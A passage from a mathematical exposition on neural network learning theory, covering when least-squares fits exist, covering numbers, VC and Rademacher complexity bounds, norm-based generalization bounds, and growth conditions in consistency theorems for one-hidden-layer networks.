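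If distance is the largest error at any input, continuous functions can no longer converge to a jump. The class is still not closed for the sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, for reasons like those in the difference quotient example. The main exception is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,z)$. Petersen and colleagues show that ReLU networks with one hidden layer form a closed class under this distance, and conjecture the same for deeper ones.

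With a finite sample, the loss depends on the network only through its outputs at the $n$ inputs. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023), in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?*, show that for squared loss a best fit exists for every data set exactly when the set of possible output lists is closed for every choice of inputs. This set is closed for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Each neuron is active at some of the observations and zero at the others, and there are finitely many such patterns. Within one pattern, a neuron's outputs are linear in its inner weights, which satisfy linear inequalities. The size of the outer weight can be moved inside the neuron, because $c\max(0,z)=\max(0,cz)$ for positive $c$. The set of possible outputs is therefore a finite union of sets defined by linear inequalities, so it is closed. With squared loss,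 these networks have a best fit even when the weights are unbounded.

The argument fails with two outputs, because each neuron then has two outer weights and they cannot both be moved inside. Lim and colleagues give an example with six observations, two-dimensional inputs and responses, and a ReLU network with two hidden neurons. For any positive whole number $t$, some weights no larger than $2t+1$ give a sum of squared errors of $5/t^2$, but no weights give zero.

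Forcing some weights to be zero, a common way to save computation, can have the same effect. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no activation function, so that it simply multiplies the input by two matrices. Let the first matrix be upper triangular and the second lower triangular, and let the target swap the two inputs. The product

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ 1/\epsilon&-1/\epsilon\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\epsilon&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\epsilon&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

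approaches the swap as $\epsilon$ tends to zero, but no permitted pair of matrices gives the swap exactly. Le and colleagues prove that if a pattern of zeros has this defect in the linear network, then the ReLU network with the same pattern has no best fit for some finite data set. They found the defect in most of the random patterns they tried for two $100\times100$ matrices in which at most a fifth of the entries could differ from zero.

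In classification, a best-fitting network can fail to exist for a simpler reason. Le and colleagues note that the usual cross-entropy loss has no minimum even with a single training example, because raising the score of the correct class always lowers the loss.

For continuously distributed inputs, depth matters. *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation* (2023) contains a proof that networks with one hidden layer always have a best fit to a continuous target. Whether this extends to deeper ReLU networks remained open until Kassing (2026), in *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property*, found a counterexample with two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. Writing $(z)_+$ for $\max(0,z)$, consider the networks

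$$\big(1+(x_2)_+-t\,(x_1)_+\big)_+ .$$

As $t$ grows, these networks approach a function that equals $1+(x_2)_+$ for negative $x_1$ and drops to zero at $x_1=0$. Kassing constructs a continuous target for which the networks' squared error exceeds that of this jump function by $25/(8t)$ plus a term of order $1/t^2$. A steeper drop therefore always reduces the error, and the rest of the proof rules out a minimum elsewhere. In a network with one hidden layer, the drop is symmetric around the jump, and some finite steepness gives a smaller error than the jump. A neuron in the second layer can switch on along a bent line, which breaks the symmetry.

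Such targets also affect fits to data. Petersen and colleagues prove that if the responses are bounded and the true function has no best approximation among networks of a given size, the weights of approximate empirical risk minimisers, with a tolerance that tends to zero, grow without limit in probability as the sample grows. This applies to ReLU networks too when Kassing's target is the true function.

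### Existence alone does not justify the bound

Consistency needs only an approximate minimiser, which exists in any class. In the two-point example, a tolerance of 0.0001 on the sum of squared errors lets the search stop at $w=4.95$. Petersen and colleagues similarly argue that in practice it is enough to get within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the lowest average loss, because bounds on the sampling error are typically of that order.

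An approximate minimiser can also be measurable without compactness. For $\eta_n > 0$, we can list all weight vectors with rational entries and take the first whose average loss is within $\eta_n$ of the infimum. Such a vector exists because the loss is continuous in the weights, so the infimum over the list equals the infimum over all weights. The chosen vector is measurable because each loss on the list is measurable, and so is the infimum of countably many measurable losses.

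Le and colleagues and Kranz and colleagues both note that adding a multiple of the squared weights to the loss restores the existence of an exact minimiser, since such a penalty implies a bound on the weights. In the two-point example, the penalty $\lambda w^2$ puts the minimum at about $w=4.2$ for $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and at about $w=12.9$ for $\lambda=10^{-12}$. Any positive $\lambda$ works, as does any finite bound on the weights, even $3.4\times10^{38}$, roughly the largest number in standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

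A bound that large has no statistical value. The network with $n-1$ neurons has a minimiser, but that minimiser reproduces the noise. The existence of a minimiser is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for consistency, so other consequences of compactness have to justify bounding the weights.

Compactness also ensures that near-minimisers lie close to minimisers. For a given sample and any radius $r$, there is a tolerance below which every approximate minimiser is within $r$ of an exact one. Otherwise there would be a sequence of approximate minimisers, with tolerances shrinking to zero, that all stay at least $r$ away from every exact one. By compactness a subsequence would converge to an exact minimiser, a contradiction. This property can fail for unrestricted classes. In the three-point example, $1.5\,\sigma(w(x-c))$ approaches the infimum for every $c$ between 0 and 1, so nearly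 optimal fits can predict almost any value between 0 and 1.5 at $x=\tfrac12$.

Compactness also helps establish the separation premise when the loss or the distance does not guarantee it. Suppose the risk is continuous and $f_0$ is its only minimizer. For each $n$, the functions in $\mathcal F_n$ at a distance of at least $\delta$ from $f_0$ form a compact set, so the risk attains a minimum there that is higher than $R(f_0)$. The gap may shrink as the classes grow.

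The third consequence, which the proofs rely on most, is that for any radius $r$, some finite list of functions comes within $r$ of every function in the class. The ordinary law of large numbers covers the functions on the list, and every other function in the class is close to one of them. Compactness guarantees that the list is finite but gives no information about its length. When the class expands with the sample, the proof also depends on how quickly that length grows with $k$, $V$ and $M$.

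## Covering numbers: how bounded weights make sample averages reliable

The length of the finite list used to approximate a class determines how many observations the uniform law requires. Calculating that number starts with the gap between average loss and risk for a single function.

### From one function to a whole class

Suppose that the inputs are random and that all responses and network outputs lie between $-V$ and $V$. Each squared loss then lies between 0 and $4V^2$. For a function $f$ chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

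$$P\big(|R_n(f)-R(f)|>t\big)\le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{nt^2}{8V^4}\Big).$$

With $V=1$, about 3,000 observations keep the gap below 0.1 with probability 95%.

For a list of $N$ such functions, the probability that at least one gap exceeds $t$ is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This step, called the union bound, multiplies the right side by $N$. Because the exponential falls quickly in $n$, the required sample size grows only with $\log N$. For a million functions, the same guarantee requires about 14,000 observations.

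For an infinite class, the length of the list is the covering number $N(r)$, the smallest number of functions in the class such that every other member is within $r$ of one of them at every input. If $f$ is within $r$ of a listed function $g$, their squared losses differ by

$$|(y-f)^2-(y-g)^2|=|f-g|\,|2y-f-g|\le 4Vr .$$

The average losses and the risks therefore each differ by at most $4Vr$, and the gaps by at most $8Vr$. Choosing $r=t/(8V)$ gives

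$$P(\Delta_n>2t)\le 2\,N\Big(\frac{t}{8V}\Big)\exp\Big(-\frac{nt^2}{8V^4}\Big).$$

The bounds on the weights contribute to this inequality by capping the outputs, which gives the $V^4$ in the exponent, and by making the covering number finite. In a sigmoid network, the bound on the outer weights caps the outputs. Hamers and Kohler cap the outputs without restricting the weights, by truncating the outputs at fixed values, but this does not make the covering number finite.

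The power $V^4$ is partly a product of this simple argument. With fixed inputs, as Shen and colleagues assume, the gap is

$$R_n(f)-\mathbb E R_n(f)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i^2-\tau^2\Big)-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\,(f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)).$$

The first term is the same for every function, so the ordinary law of large numbers applies to it. The second term is linear in $f$. If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the second term with $V^2$ in place of $V^4$.

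### Counting the functions in a parameter box

If the parameter set is a box, rounding the weights produces the list. Suppose the network has $P$ weights, each restricted to an interval of length $B$ centred at zero, and that changing every weight by at most $\eta$ changes the output by at most $L\eta$ at every input.

1. Place grid points at the multiples of $r/L$. An interval of length $B$ contains at most $1+LB/r$ of them.

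2. Round each weight towards zero, to the nearest grid point in that direction. No weight moves by more than $r/L$, so the output changes by at most $r$.

3. The rounded network is one of at most $(1+LB/r)^P$ networks. Hence
$$\log N(r)\le P\log\Big(1+\frac{LB}{r}\Big).$$

In *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, Ou and Bölcskei (2024) use the same construction for deep networks. Rounding towards zero never increases a weight's absolute value, so the rounded network still satisfies limits such as $V$ and $M$.

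For example, a sigmoid network with $d=2$ inputs between $-1$ and 1, $k=10$ neurons and $V=M=5$ has 41 weights, each between $-5$ and 5, so $B=10$. The sensitivity bound from the compactness proof gives $L=(k+1)+\frac V4(d+1)=14.75$. At radius 0.1 the log covering number is at most $41\log 1476\approx299$. In base 2 this is about 432, so 432 bits, or between ten and eleven per weight, are enough to store any network in the class to within 0.1.

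A hundredfold increase in $LB$ adds $41\log100\approx189$ to the bound. Doubling the number of neurons raises the number of weights to 81 and nearly doubles the bound, to 591. It is 633 if one allows for the larger $L$ of the wider network. In this count, large weights therefore add much less to the bound than extra neurons do.

Allowing larger weights requires a much larger sample when it also raises the outputs. With $V=1$ and $M=5$, the inequality for $\Delta_n$ requires about 1.3 million observations to keep the gap below 0.1 over the whole class with probability 95%. Raising $V$ to 5 increases the log covering number only from 404 to 479, but it multiplies $V^4$ by 625, so the required sample rises to about 965 million. These figures are very conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that jump between the two ends of their range. For squared loss and bounded outputs,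 Ou and Bölcskei use a finer argument that gives an estimation error of order $\log N/n$ instead of the square root of that ratio.

Weights have a stronger effect in deep networks, because each layer multiplies the outputs of the one before. Consider a ReLU network with $D$ layers of weights, at most $W$ neurons per layer and all weights between $-b$ and $b$, where $b\ge1$. For inputs between 0 and 1, Ou and Bölcskei use the sensitivity constant $L=D(W+1)^Db^{D-1}$ and obtain

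$$\log_2N(r)\le 30\,W^2D\,\log_2\frac{(W+1)^Db^D}{r}.$$

Here $\log b$ is multiplied by an extra factor of $D$. With 60 layers of 60 neurons and $r=0.1$, raising the limit on the weights from 1 to 10 increases the bound by about 55%.

They also prove a lower bound of the same form for networks with $W$ and $D$ of at least 60. The proof constructs piecewise linear functions with on the order of $W^2D$ breakpoints whose heights the network can set separately. Larger weights allow a wider range of heights, so more of these functions are at least a given distance apart. A better way of counting therefore cannot remove the growth with $\log b$. However, the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 2.8 billion, so the bounds establish how the covering number scales but only loosely constrain its value for a particular network.

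A parameter box is also a poor way to cap the outputs of a deep ReLU network. With ten inputs, ten neurons in each of two hidden layers and every weight at most 1, the output can reach 1,111. Ou and Bölcskei therefore cut off the outputs separately in their regression result.

### Which weights need a bound

The uniform law can fail even when the outputs are bounded and there are few weights. The standard example is the family of functions $\sin(ax)$, which has one parameter and outputs between $-1$ and 1.

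The counterexample uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures the capacity of a class of yes-or-no rules. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, half-spaces in the plane shatter any three points that do not lie on a line, but they cannot shatter any set of four. In $d$ dimensions their VC dimension is $d+1$. If a class shatters arbitrarily large sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

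Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *Neural Network Learning*, show that the rules "$\sin(ax)$ is positive" have infinite VC dimension when $a$ is free. Take the points $1,2,4,\dots,2^{m-1}$ and any binary digits $b_1,\dots,b_m$, and set

$$a=2\pi\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m b_j2^{-j}+2^{-(m+1)}\Big).$$

Multiplying $a$ by $2^{i-1}$ shifts the binary expansion so that $b_i$ becomes the first digit after the point. Whole turns do not affect the sine, so $\sin(ax_i)$ is negative if $b_i=1$ and positive if $b_i=0$. The digits 1, 0, 1 give $a=2\pi\times0.6875$, and $\sin(ax)$ is negative at $x=1$, positive at $x=2$ and negative at $x=4$.

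The same family can fit noise in regression. If the inputs are continuously distributed, then with probability one, Kronecker's theorem on simultaneous approximation implies that some $a$ brings $\sin(ax_i)$ as close as desired to any given responses between $-1$ and $1$ at all $n$ inputs. If the true function is zero and the responses are $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to zero, while every function has a risk of at least 1. Hence $\Delta_n\ge1$ at every sample size.

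Limiting the frequency to $|a|\le A$ removes the problem on the interval $[0,1]$. Because $|\sin(ax)-\sin(a'x)|\le|a-a'|$ on this interval, frequencies spaced $2r$ apart give a cover of radius $r$ with about $A/r$ functions. With $A=100$ and $r=0.1$, the cover needs about 1,000 functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is only 6.9. A limit well above 100 would still rule out Anthony and Bartlett's construction for 20 points, which uses frequencies of up to about 3.3 million when rescaled to fit $[0,1]$.

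For an increasing sigmoid, the inner weights need no bound. A neuron's output exceeds a level $u$ exactly when $\gamma^\top x+\gamma_0$ exceeds $\sigma^{-1}(u)$, so the inputs that satisfy this condition form a half-space, however large the inner weights are. Gábor Lugosi and Kenneth Zeger used this fact in 1995 to prove consistency while bounding only the outer weights.

The count needs one more ingredient, Sauer's lemma. A class with VC dimension $h$ can produce at most $(em/h)^h$ labellings of $m$ points if $m\ge h$, far fewer than $2^m$ when $m$ is large. Now round a neuron's outputs at the $n$ observed inputs down to multiples of $q$. The result depends only on which of the levels $q,2q,3q,\dots$ below 1 the output exceeds at each input, which makes at most $n/q$ comparisons. Each one checks whether $\gamma^\top x_i+\gamma_0$ exceeds a fixed number, and rules of this kind have VC dimension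 at most $d+1$. There are therefore at most

$$\Big(\frac{en}{q(d+1)}\Big)^{d+1}$$

different rounded neurons. Two neurons that round to the same values differ by at most $q$ at every observed input.

To cover the whole network at radius $r$, set $q=r/(2V)$, so that replacing the neurons changes the output by at most $r/2$, and spend the other $r/2$ on rounding the outer weights. The log covering number at the observed inputs is then at most

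$$k(d+1)\log\frac{2eVn}{(d+1)r}+(k+1)\log\Big(1+\frac{4V(k+1)}{r}\Big),$$

which does not contain $M$. In the example with ten neurons, $V=5$ and $r=0.1$, this comes to about 496 for 10,000 observations. The parameter box gives 299 when $M=5$, but its count grows with $\log M$ and becomes the larger of the two once $M$ exceeds about 3,600.

With random inputs this list depends on the sample, so the union bound does not apply to it directly. Symmetrisation, the usual remedy, compares the sample average with the average over a second, imaginary sample. Tossing a coin to decide whether to swap each observation with its counterpart leaves the distribution unchanged. Once the $2n$ observations are fixed, the list is fixed too, and Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to the coin tosses, which are still random.

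Shen and colleagues derive their covering bound from a theorem of Anthony and Bartlett, and it also contains $V$ and the number of weights but not $M$. They state it for the largest difference at any input. In that distance the covering number must grow with $M$, because steep neurons that rise at slightly different places differ by almost 1 somewhere between them, and a larger $M$ leaves room for more such neurons. Measuring differences only at the observed inputs avoids this dependence on $M$ and adds a term of order $P\log n$ to the log covering number. The uniform law still holds with this correction, because Shen and colleagues already assume that $P\log P$ is small relative to $n$, which implies that $P\log n$ is too.

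Monotonicity is essential to this argument, and the VC dimension of the whole network can be misleading. Anthony and Bartlett define an activation function that looks almost exactly like the standard sigmoid,

$$s(x)=\sigma(x)+c\,x^3e^{-x^2}\sin x ,$$

where $c$ is a small positive number. Two neurons with inner weights $a$ and $-a$ combine to

$$s(ax)+s(-ax)-1=2c\,(ax)^3e^{-a^2x^2}\sin(ax),$$

which has the same sign as $\sin(ax)$ for positive $a$ and $x$. The signs of these two-neuron networks therefore have infinite VC dimension, although the outer weights and the constant add up to only 3 in absolute value. But the output never exceeds $c$, and $s$ is an increasing function, so the covering bound for monotone sigmoids applies at every radius. The VC dimension counts a change of sign however small it is, while regression with squared loss depends on the size of the difference.

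A ReLU neuron also exceeds a given level on a half-space, but its output is unbounded. Even with an outer weight of 1, $\max(0,wx)$ can become arbitrarily large as $w$ grows. In *Asymptotic Properties of ReLU FFN Sieve Estimators*, Fabozzi, Fallahgoul and colleagues (2024) extend the results of Shen and colleagues to multilayer ReLU networks. They limit every weight, both to make the output Lipschitz in the weights with a known constant and to bound the covering number. Bounding the covering number doesn't require limiting every weight, however, because ReLU networks of a fixed size have finite VC dimension whatever their weights, and one can truncate their outputs.

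### Norm bounds and very wide networks

All the covering bounds so far grow with the number of neurons, so they are of little use for a network with more weights than observations, even if all its weights are tiny. A norm bound limits the total size of the weights and can give a guarantee that does not depend on the width.

Bartlett proved such a result for classification in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996) and gave the full proofs in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998). The probability of misclassifying a new example is at most the proportion of training examples that the network either gets wrong or classifies with an output smaller than $\theta$ in absolute value, plus a term that depends on the capacity of the class at scale $\theta$. Bartlett measures this capacity by the fat-shattering dimension, a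 version of the VC dimension. It counts a set of points as shattered only if we can fix a value at each point so that, for every choice of "above" or "below" at each point, some function in the class is on the chosen side of every value by at least $\theta$.

If only the outer weights satisfy a bound $V$, the fat-shattering dimension is at most of order $V^2d/\theta^2$, up to logarithmic factors. If each neuron's inner weights also satisfy the same bound and the inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, it is at most of order $V^6\log d/\theta^4$. Neither expression depends on the number of neurons.

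The proof relies on a sampling argument that Barron attributes to Maurey. A network whose outer weights have absolute values summing to $V$ is $V$ times a weighted average of neurons, some with their sign reversed. Drawing $m$ neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute outer weights, and giving each an outer weight of $V/m$ with its original sign produces a smaller network. Its expected squared difference from the original is at most $V^2/m$. With $V=5$, every network of a million neurons therefore has a network of 2,500 neurons within 0.1 of it in root mean square. A list of networks of 2,500 neurons can then cover the large class. For networks with only ten neurons, counting the weights gives a far shorter list.

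Rademacher complexity makes the independence of width easier to see. It measures how well a class can match random signs:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i f(x_i),$$

where each $\xi_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss. A class that can reproduce any list of signs has complexity 1 or more, while a single function has complexity zero. By symmetrisation, the expected largest excess of risk over average loss is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. For squared loss with responses and outputs between $-V$ and $V$, that is at most $8V\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)$.

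For a network with one hidden layer, the sum in the definition is linear in the outer weights. Under the constraint $\sum|\alpha_j|\le V$, a linear function is largest when one outer weight takes the whole budget and the others are zero. Hence

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)\le V\,\mathbb E\,\sup_{g}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i g(x_i)\Big|,$$

where $g$ is a single neuron or the constant 1. A class with a million neurons can match random signs no better than this bound for one neuron.

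An increasing sigmoid neuron is an average of half-space indicators, one for each level between 0 and 1, so it matches the signs no better than the best half-space does. Sauer's lemma limits the number of half-space patterns, and a standard bound on the maximum of finitely many random sums gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)\le V\sqrt{\frac{2(d+1)\log\frac{en}{d+1}+2\log2}{n}} .$$

With $V=1$ and $d=2$, about 510,000 observations are enough to bring the expected excess of risk over average loss below 0.1 for every network in the class, regardless of the number of neurons or the size of the inner weights. The earlier argument required 1.3 million observations for ten neurons, although its bound held with 95% probability rather than in expectation.

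Bounding the inner weights becomes valuable when there are many inputs. Since the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, one can remove it from the sum at the cost of a constant factor, a step known as contraction. What is left is linear in the inner weights, and the largest value again comes from a single coordinate. For inputs between $-1$ and 1 the result is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)\le V\Big(\frac M2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d+2)}{n}}+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

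With 10,000 observations, $V=M=5$ and two inputs, the bound based on half-spaces is 0.37 and the bound that uses $M$ is 0.29, so using $M$ helps only a little. With 1,000 inputs, the two bounds are 4.1 and 0.54. The outputs never exceed 5, so a complexity bound of 4.1 guarantees almost nothing. But the second bound is proportional to $M$, so it helps only if the inner weights are small. The bound based on the parameter box depends on $M$ only through its logarithm.

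### Products of norms in deep networks

A common choice in deep networks is to bound the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of each layer's weight matrix. If layer $j$ has norm at most $M_j$, the relevant quantity is the product $K=M_1M_2\cdots M_D$.

To bound the Rademacher complexity, one peels off the layers one at a time. Removing a layer contributes a factor $M_j$ for the matrix and, through contraction, a factor of 2 for the activation function. In 2015 Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro obtained a bound proportional to $2^DK/\sqrt n$ in this way. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, peel off the layers inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then contribute $\log 2^D=D\log2$, and choosing the scale of the exponential well reduces this to a square root. For ReLU networks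 without constant terms and inputs of Euclidean length at most 1,

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)\le\frac{K\,\big(\sqrt{2D\log2}+1\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

With ten layers, the factor of 1,024 shrinks to 4.7. Another version of the bound doesn't depend on depth, up to logarithmic factors, but it decreases only at the rate $n^{-1/4}$.

*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) gives a bound that often doesn't depend on depth and keeps the rate $n^{-1/2}$. The bound also uses each matrix's spectral norm, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and the two are equal only if the matrix has rank one. If the spectral norm limit is half the Frobenius norm limit in every layer, the factor multiplying $K/\sqrt n$ is at most $15\sqrt2\approx21.2$ at any depth. Because this constant is large, the bound in this example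 improves on that of Golowich and colleagues only beyond about 295 layers.

Golowich and colleagues show that limits on the spectral norms alone do not give a guarantee independent of width, since their lower bound for that case grows with the square root of the width. They also prove that a factor of order $K/\sqrt n$ is unavoidable under Frobenius limits. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) extends these kinds of upper and lower bounds to more general activation functions, using the fact that the class contains linear functions or functions close to linear. With ReLU, two neurons give $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=x$, and the two layers each have Frobenius norm $\sqrt2$. A network with norm product $K$ can therefore represent the line $\frac K2x$ and its negative, and these two functions alone have a complexity of about $0.4K/\sqrt n$ when the inputs are $\pm1$.

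The product of the layers' norms is a more meaningful measure than any single layer's norm because positive factors pass through a ReLU, so multiplying one layer by $c>0$ and dividing the next by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. For example, $6\max(0,x)$ can have inner and outer weights 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or 100 and 0.06. Limiting only the inner weight to 1 excludes the last two pairs but no functions, since one can always shrink the inner weight and enlarge the outer one. In a sigmoid network, however, the inner weight sets the steepness, and changing the outer weight cannot compensate for a limit on it.

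Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, give this invariance as a reason for bounding the product of the layers' norms rather than their sum. A limit on the sum of squares also bounds the product. For two weights, $w_1^2+w_2^2\ge2|w_1w_2|$, with equality when the weights are equal in size, so the smallest sum of squares among all rescaled versions is $2|w_1w_2|$. The invariance is exact only without constant terms. To include them, Huang and colleagues add the squared constants and 1 to the squared norm of each layer except the last, and rescaling the layers changes the resulting product.

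Golowich and colleagues use a chain of single ReLU neurons to illustrate what a good bound should achieve. However many neurons the chain has, it computes the same functions as one neuron whose weight vector has length $K$, so its complexity should depend on $K$ and not on the depth. In a parameter box, however, every link in the chain counts as an additional weight.

In wide networks, the product $K$ of the layers' Frobenius norms can be very large. Even norms of 2 make it grow like $2^D$ with the depth $D$. For example, a network with 100 inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output might start training with random weights of mean zero and variance 0.02, a common choice. Its four square weight matrices then have norms of about 14 and its last layer about 1.4, so $K$ is about 57,000. With a million observations, the bound of Golowich and colleagues is about 206, while the network's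 outputs at inputs of length 1 are typically about 0.14 in size.

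## How fast the bounds may grow: consistency theorems for regression

With a fixed number of inputs, the log covering number of sigmoid networks with one hidden layer is of order $k\log(kV)$. The uniform law therefore still holds over expanding classes if $k$ and $V$ grow slowly enough relative to $n$. White gave a growth condition that ensures consistency in 1990. Lugosi and Zeger relaxed his assumptions in 1995, and Shen and colleagues later proved a version for fixed inputs.

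### Three theorems

All three theorems assume independent observations and a network with one hidden layer. The number of neurons and the bounds on the weights tend to infinity, which makes the union of the classes dense.

| | White | Lugosi and Zeger | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Random and bounded | Random, any distribution | Fixed, in a closed, bounded region |
| Responses | Bounded | Finite $p$-th moment | Continuous $f_0$ plus noise with finite variance |
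| Limited weights | Outer and inner | Outer only | Outer and inner |
| Must tend to zero | $kV^4\log(kV)/n$ | $kV^{2p}\log(kV)/n$ | $kV^2\log(kV)/n$ |

White limits the sum of all neurons' absolute inner weights to $kV$. This limit affects the covering number only through its logarithm, so it contributes only $\log(kV)$ to the growth condition. Barron describes White's result as convergence of the overall risk as the sample and the network grow. The result doesn't give a rate.

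Lugosi and Zeger measure the loss by $|y-f(x)|^p$, with $p\ge1$. For squared loss ($p=2$), their growth condition is the same as White's, but the inner weights are unconstrained, the responses can be unbounded, and the true function need not be continuous. The classes are not compact, so the estimate may have to be an approximate minimiser.

Lugosi and Zeger also prove almost sure convergence, under the further condition that $V^{2p}/n^{1-\delta}$ tends to zero for some $\delta>0$. Convergence in probability makes a large error unlikely at any given large sample size, but large errors may still recur as data accumulate. With almost sure convergence, they eventually stop with probability one. Under the further condition, the probability of a large gap between average loss and risk is at most about $e^{-cn^\delta}$ for some positive $c$. These probabilities have a finite sum over all $n$, so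 with probability one only finitely many large gaps occur. If $V$ is a power of $n$, the main growth condition already implies the further condition.

Written out in full, the condition of Shen and colleagues is

$$\frac{P\,V^2\log(VP)}{n}\longrightarrow0,\qquad P=k(d+2)+1,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights. The inner bound $M$ does not appear in it. Their conclusion is that the average of $(\hat f(x_i)-f_0(x_i))^2$ over the sample inputs converges to zero in probability. It says nothing directly about other inputs. In the published version, Shen and colleagues assume slightly more about the noise, namely a finite moment of some order above two.

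If each outer weight stays below a constant, then $V$ grows no faster than $k$, so $k$ may increase at any rate slower than $(n/\log n)^{1/3}$. If $k$ grows like $\log V$, then $V$ may increase at any rate slower than $\sqrt n/\log n$. Replacing $V^2$ with $V^4$ lowers these limits to $(n/\log n)^{1/5}$ and $n^{1/4}/\sqrt{\log n}$, respectively.

### Why the power of $V$ differs

Write $h=f-f_0$. With random inputs, the gap between average loss and risk is

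$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i^2-\tau^2\Big)-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i h(x_i)+\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(x_i)^2-\mathbb E\,h(X)^2\Big).$$

For fixed inputs, the gap consists of the first two terms, and we only need to control a term linear in $h$. Random inputs add the last bracket, which contains an average of squares that can be as large as a multiple of $V^2$.

An average of $n$ independent terms of size $V^2$ typically differs from its mean by about $V^2/\sqrt n$, and an average of terms of size $V$ by about $V/\sqrt n$. With $V=10$ and 10,000 observations, these deviations are 1 and 0.1. The largest deviation over a list of $N$ functions is greater by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log N}$. Multiplying both deviations by this factor, squaring them and substituting $\log N\approx k\log(kV)$ gives the two growth conditions.

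Shen and colleagues use symmetrisation and hold the noise values fixed, so the typical size of the sum depends on the noise only through $\frac1n\sum\varepsilon_i^2$. Because this average settles near $\tau^2$, a finite variance is enough here, and the noise need not be bounded.

Random inputs do not make the fourth power unavoidable. Suppose $y$, $f$ and $f_0$ all lie between $-V$ and $V$. On one observation, the loss of $f$ exceeds that of $f_0$ by

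$$(y-f)^2-(y-f_0)^2=(f_0-f)(2y-f-f_0),$$

which is at most $4V|f-f_0|$ in absolute value. Its mean is $\|f-f_0\|^2$ and its standard deviation is at most $4V\|f-f_0\|$, so functions close to the truth have small fluctuations. For a function on a list of length $N$ to match the average loss of $f_0$ by luck, $\|f-f_0\|^2$ can be at most of order $V\|f-f_0\|\sqrt{\log N/n}$. Dividing by $\|f-f_0\|$ and squaring shows that the squared error of such a function is at most of order $V^2\log N/n$. For bounded responses, then, a sharper proof gives the condition with $V^2$ for random inputs too. The proofs with $V^4$ control the gap equally tightly over the whole class, including functions so far from the truth that the fit would never select them.

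### Responses without a bound

Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded losses, but even normally distributed noise makes the responses unbounded. Lugosi and Zeger therefore truncate the responses in the proof, while the estimate still uses the original data.

1. Fix a level $L$ and let $y_i^L$ be the response cut off at $\pm L$. For example, with $L=10$ a response of 13 becomes 10.

2. Compare the two average losses. By the triangle inequality for $p$-th power averages, every function $f$ satisfies
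$$\left|\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-f(x_i)|^p\Big)^{1/p}-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i^L-f(x_i)|^p\Big)^{1/p}\right|\le\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-y_i^L|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$
The right side does not involve $f$, so the ordinary law of large numbers controls it for the whole class at once.

3. Apply the uniform law to the truncated responses. Their losses lie between 0 and $(L+V)^p$, which is at most $(2V)^p$ once $V$ has passed $L$. The square of this range gives the factor $V^{2p}$ in the growth condition.

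4. Let $n$ tend to infinity first and $L$ afterwards. The error from truncation then tends to zero because the $p$-th moment is finite.

The order of the limits matters, because a heavy-tailed response can require a very large $L$. Suppose the probability that $|Y|$ exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$ for $t\ge1$. The second moment is 3 and the third is infinite. The mean squared difference between $Y$ and its truncation at $L\ge1$ is $1/L$, so $L$ must exceed 100 to keep the root mean squared difference below 0.1. If $V=n^{1/10}$, then $V$ does not reach 100 until $n=10^{20}$. The theorem therefore covers this distribution but gives no guarantee for a sample of any size that someone could collect.

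### A schedule worked through

If $k=n^{1/2}$ and $V=n^{1/10}$, the expression with $V^4$ equals $0.6\,n^{-0.1}\log n$ and the one with $V^2$ equals $0.6\,n^{-0.3}\log n$. Both tend to zero, so this schedule satisfies the conditions of all three theorems (with $p=2$).

| $n$ | $k$ | $V$ | $kV^4\log(kV)/n$ | $kV^2\log(kV)/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 32 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.52 |
| $10^6$ | 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.13 |
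| $10^{12}$ | $10^6$ | 15.8 | 1.0 | 0.0042 |
| $10^{20}$ | $10^{10}$ | 100 | 0.28 | 0.000028 |

The expression with $V^4$ increases until $n$ is about 22,000 and is no smaller at a million observations than at a thousand. It does not fall below 0.1 until $n$ is about $3\times10^{25}$.

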